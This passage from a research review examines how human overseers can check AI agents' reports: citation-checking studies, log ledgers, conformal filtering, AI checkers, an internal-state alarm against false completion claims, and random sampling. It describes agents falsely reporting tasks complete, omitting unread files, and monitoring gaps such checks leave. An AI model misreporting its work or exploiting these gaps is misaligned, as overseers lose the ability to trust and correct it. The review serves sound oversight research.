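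Showing evidence also stopped improving accuracy on the 280 sentences in a later round, when raters from the same pool had become much better at the task with practice. Showing them the full output with a confidence score now lowered their accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%. A display that helps new overseers may therefore be useless or harmful to experienced ones.

### Links from claims to passages

Many systems link to evidence instead of quoting it, which keeps the page short and the detail one click away. This mainly helps with length limits. A link can't supply information that the record lacks, and unless somebody opens it, it doesn't restrain a writer who is rewarded for approval.

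People rarely check the citations in a chatbot's answers. In an experiment by Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions, and some received answers with one or five citations. They checked citations in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or just under 10%. Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the researchers had taken the links at random from other people's questions, though they trusted answers with relevant links more than those with random ones.

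In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine AI assistants. For every assistant, the students pointed at or clicked on references less than 25% of the time. They paid the most attention to ChatGPT's references, pointing at them about 22% of the time and clicking on them about 12% of the time. The sample is tiny, but the students had more reason to check references than most readers do.

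A reader who opens a link may also find that the page doesn't support the claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark of research agents in which the share of citations that supported their claims ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with web search. If 10% of citations fail and readers open 10% of all citations, they will see about one of the ten bad citations in every hundred.

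Exact passages help people who read them check answers faster. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 people check 15 AI-extracted answers about three news articles on wildlife conservation, after making about 30% of the answers false. People given the whole article were right 85.7% of the time and took 45.8 seconds per correct judgement. People given only the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer were right 83.1% of the time, which was not a statistically significant difference, and took 33.0 seconds per correct judgement.

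For answers that combined several parts of an article, accuracy was somewhat lower with the three paragraphs than with the whole text, though this difference wasn't significant either. Overseers' questions more often need answers of this kind. The analysis also excluded people who left the evidence unopened most of the time, so it shows how much passages help readers who look at them, not how many readers would look.

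In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) tested links to the steps of an analysis, which is closer to linking a report to a log. Ninety people whose work involved data analysis rated ten statements about visitors to an online shop from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). On average, they rated the four false statements at 1.63 when they had no explanation, 0.03 when they could see the program code, and −2.17 when they could see the linked steps.

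However, the interface had already opened the panel with the steps and marked the errors in red. The experiment therefore shows that people understand a clear warning, but it does not show whether they would follow a link and find an unmarked error. It also measured only how accurate the statements seemed to people, and not what they would do about them.

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tests an interface that matches each claim in an AI answer with evidence from scientific papers. The interface marks unsupported claims and lists claims from the papers that the answer left out, which ordinary citations can't do. Twenty-six researchers used it to edit AI-written text. They trusted the AI less than when they had ordinary citations, but they didn't rewrite its text any more heavily. Checking and rewriting took effort, and the extra information cluttered the screen.

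Two related proposals haven't been tested with people. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that every key claim in a research agent's report should link to specific evidence, and that contradictions should be left visible. *DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) describes a tool for evaluating documents that links each point to a passage and makes reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. That order could reduce the AI's influence on reviewers' judgements, but the demonstration, on one research paper, didn't measure whether it does.

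### Ledgers written before the question

An overseer may need to ask new questions about old work, such as whether any agent emailed a stranger last month. Rereading every log for every question takes a lot of work. Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026), in *Write Once, Check Many*, had a model condense each of 900 agent logs into a *ledger*, a factual record of the agent's actions and their results without any judgement of them. The model wasn't told which rules the ledger would be used to check. Another copy of the model then got one rule and had to decide from the ledger alone whether the agent had broken it.

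They measured accuracy by the *AUC*, the probability that a log that breaks the rule gets a higher suspicion score than one that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5. For one set of rules that required combining several facts, such as a ban on emailing anyone the user hadn't mentioned, the ledger reader had an AUC of 0.777. The same model scored 0.706 when it reread the complete logs, and a model more than twice its size scored 0.713. Across eight sets of rules, the ledger reader was significantly better than the same model with the full logs on four, and there was no clear difference on the others. Checking a long log against eight rules took 45,000 to 50,000 tokens with a ledger, including the tokens used to write it, and 240,000 without one.

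The ledgers worked well when they kept each action together with its recipient, amount or file, but badly when the evidence was elsewhere. On two rules about message content, the model's AUC was 0.127 lower with the ledger than with the full log. For agents that operated a computer, it was 0.770 with the ledger and 0.896 with the full log, because the revealing details were in long files and command outputs. One ledger reduced ten purchases to a single line and omitted the amount needed to apply a spending rule.

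Ledgers address length limits, and a separate writer that doesn't know the question may have less reason than the agent to make the agent look good. But ledgers still lose information, and they lose it at an earlier step, where one omission affects every later check, so Nagarajan and colleagues recommend keeping the complete logs. The researchers didn't test agents that try to hide evidence from the ledger, and all the readers were AI models. No human trial has shown whether overseers would do better with a ledger than with an ordinary report.

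### Stated confidence and deleted claims

Abstention and stated uncertainty address missing information. Besides admitting a gap, a system can pass the question to someone who can find out more.

Jain and colleagues tested this kind of handover. They ran their AI fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and defined its confidence as the share of usable runs that agreed with the most common verdict. This measure tracked accuracy fairly well. They accepted the AI's verdict if its confidence was above 0.62. For the other 280 sentences, they used the majority verdict of several people. Accuracy on the whole set rose from 87.7% to 89.3%. When the people also saw the search results and quoted evidence, accuracy reached 91.3%.

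Some of that last gain may come from practice, since people who had taken part in earlier rounds could return. The researchers also chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, which slightly inflates the result. A more basic limit is that nobody checked the sentences the AI was confident about, and the published figures imply that these contained about three-quarters of the errors remaining at 91.3% accuracy. Sending only doubtful cases to people leaves confident mistakes uncorrected, and a writer rewarded for sounding sure will tend to make such mistakes.

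*Conformal* methods use confidence scores to delete claims until the rest meet a chosen error rate. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) developed this approach in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect *n* reports of the kind the system will write, split them into claims, and have people label each claim true or false.
2. Give every claim a confidence score. For each report *i*, let *rᵢ* be the highest score of any false claim in it. Deleting every claim with a score of *rᵢ* or less would leave only true ones.
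3. Choose the acceptable share of reports with an error, *α*. Sort the values of *rᵢ* from lowest to highest and set the threshold *q* to the value at position *(n + 1)(1 − α)*, rounded up.
4. In each new report, delete every claim with a score of *q* or less.

With 19 labelled reports and an *α* of 10%, *q* is the 18th lowest value of *r*. A new report still contains a false claim after the deletions only if its *r* is above *q*. If the new report comes from the same source as the labelled ones, its *r* is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, and only the top two are above *q*. The probability that a false claim remains is therefore at most 2 in 20, or 10%.

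The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are poor, but poor scores make the system delete more true claims. Suppose every report contains exactly one false claim and the scores are random. Then *q* will be higher than about 90% of all scores, so the system will delete about 90% of the true claims to meet a 10% limit. With perfect scores, it would delete only the false claims. Mohri and Hashimoto reported that, on factual questions and mathematics problems, they could guarantee correctness for 80% to 90% of outputs while keeping most of the original content. They didn't test how readers used the outputs, so the method has not been tried with human overseers.

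The guarantee holds on average over many reports, not for each one. It also stops holding if a new model or a harder kind of task makes new reports unlike the labelled ones.

The larger problem for an overseer is that deleting a false claim can leave an omission in its place. In the billing review, a conformal filter might correctly delete "The rest is sound" but leave the manager unaware of the four unread files. The system could instead list the deleted claims under a heading such as "Not established". The guarantee would still hold, because it covers only claims presented as true. As with the incident reports that lacked a cause, whether to show a doubtful claim depends on how much leaving it out would hurt the reader.

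### A second system as checker

A separate checker, such as FaithDetector, mainly addresses reward for approval, because its own reward need not depend on making the work look finished.

An AI checker that is instructed to justify answers can lead people to accept more false ones. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, a third group saw an AI explanation instead of the article. The researchers told this group that a different AI would check each answer, but the checker was the same model that had extracted the answers, and it had been instructed to justify them. People in this group were the fastest, at 25.4 seconds per correct judgement, and they accepted 86.5% of the answers, although only about 70% were true. Their overall accuracy of 80.8% was not significantly lower than the other groups', but the published averages imply that they accepted about 60% of the false answers, compared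 with 26% for people with the whole article and 19% for those with the three paragraphs.

A checker that really looks for errors may still miss those that come from a misunderstanding it shares with the writer. Suppose a writer gets 5 claims in 100 wrong and a checker misses one error in ten. If their mistakes are independent, 0.5 errors per 100 claims will get through. But if the checker shares the misunderstanding behind half of the writer's errors, it will miss all of those and one in ten of the rest, so 2.75 will get through.

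Eigner and colleagues make the same point about AI-produced research, where two systems that misread a claim in the same way will agree with each other. In their proposed framework, each checking tool works from the original statement of a claim, never from another tool's version of it. The auditor sees the claims, the source and the finished files, but not the reasoning of the system that produced them. It also changes one assumption or number at a time and repeats the check. If the check still passes when the change should have mattered, the check never tested that item. In a demonstration, the framework split one ambiguous claim into two readings, then proved one and refuted the other. They haven't tested the framework in a human trial or measured how many shared errors the safeguards prevent.

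Another way to avoid a second misreading is to examine the agent's internal state instead of its text. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, did this for reports that falsely claim a task is complete. They gave three small open models tasks such as answering a question from a file that the agent couldn't open. Some agents used another source or guessed, then reported success without mentioning it. At each step *t*, the researchers recorded a list of numbers *hₜ* from inside the model. They joined three such lists and calculated

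*risk = σ(w · [h₁, recent average, h_T] + b)*

where *h₁* comes from the first step and *h_T* from the one that produces the final report. The recent average covers the two or three steps before the report, with more weight on the later ones. The weights *w* and the constant *b* come from training on labelled runs, and *σ* turns the result into a risk between 0 and 1.

The AUC was between 0.91 and 0.93 for the three models. The two AI judges that read the reports and logs, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o-mini, scored no more than 0.84, but both are much weaker than current models. The risk was often high before the agent wrote its report, so Xu and colleagues had the agent review its own history and correct any unsupported claim when the risk passed 0.5.

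| Model and instructions | False completion reports without the alarm | With the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, urged to finish | 57.9% | 18.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B, urged to be honest | 37.7% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, urged to finish | 80.9% | 19.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, urged to be honest | 33.1% | 9.8% |

People labelled these reports by hand, so the agents hadn't merely learned to avoid setting off the alarm. Asking for honesty helped by itself, and adding the alarm helped further. The percentages exclude runs that ended without a usable report.

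The detection scores may overstate how well the method detects misreporting. All the false reports came from tasks that the researchers had obstructed, while the honest ones included tasks that went smoothly. Part of the classifier's score could therefore come from detecting that something had gone wrong, whether or not the agent reported it. The classifier also doesn't identify which sentence is false. To use it, an organization needs access to the model's internals and labelled runs from that model, which rules out most users of commercial agents. If an agent mistakenly treats a task as finished, perhaps because a subagent reported it as finished, its internal state may contain no sign of the failure. Xu and colleagues didn't test whether the classifier helps human overseers.

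### Checking a random sample

An overseer can avoid depending on any AI checker by comparing a random selection of claims with the raw records. If a share *p* of the claims is unsupported and the overseer checks *n* of them, the probability of missing every unsupported one is

*(1 − p)ⁿ*

If 5% of the claims are unsupported, 20 checks will miss them all with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A 95% chance of finding at least one takes 59 checks, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. If only 1% are unsupported, it takes 299.

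The formula assumes a very large number of claims. If a single report has 100 claims and five are unsupported, an overseer who checks 20 would miss all five about 32% of the time, and would need to check 45 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Most coding agents' reports contain only a few claims, so an overseer would normally sample across many reports. Such a sample can show how far to trust an agent in general, but not whether a particular report is right.

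The calculation also assumes that the person recognizes every unsupported claim they check. If they recognize only 70%, the chance of finding one falls from 5% to 3.5% per check. They would then find nothing in twenty checks about 49% of the time, and would need 85 checks instead of 59 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. At the speed of the people who had whole articles in the study by Irons and colleagues, 59 checks would take about 45 minutes. Jain and colleagues' raters, who often had to search the web, averaged about 14 sentences an hour across the different displays, so 59 would take them over four hours.

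Checking a sample of a report's claims helps address the problem of models being rewarded for approval, particularly if developers penalize the false claims this uncovers during training. It doesn't supply missing information, and it can't reveal omissions if the overseer samples only claims in the report.

If the agent in the billing review had written only true sentences about the 11 files it opened, the manager could check every sentence and find nothing wrong. Sampling actions from the log wouldn't reveal the four unread files either, since the log contains only what the agent did. The manager has to start from the list of 15 files. If they pick five at random and look for each one in the log, they have an 85% chance of picking at least one that the agent never opened.

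The framework of Eigner and colleagues follows the same principle. It fixes the list of research claims before any tool runs. The auditor later works out independently which check covers which claim, so a claim that nobody checked shows up as a gap. A person steps in at four points: to state the claims and what would count as success, to review how the system interpreted them, to decide what to do about each mismatch, and to confirm the record of who contributed what. This directs human attention to questions of meaning instead of spreading it evenly, as random sampling would.

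Random sampling is also a poor way to find a single serious event. If an agent took 60 actions and one of them deleted a customer database, a sample of 10 actions would include the deletion only 17% of the time. An overseer who is worried about deletions should search the complete log for them.
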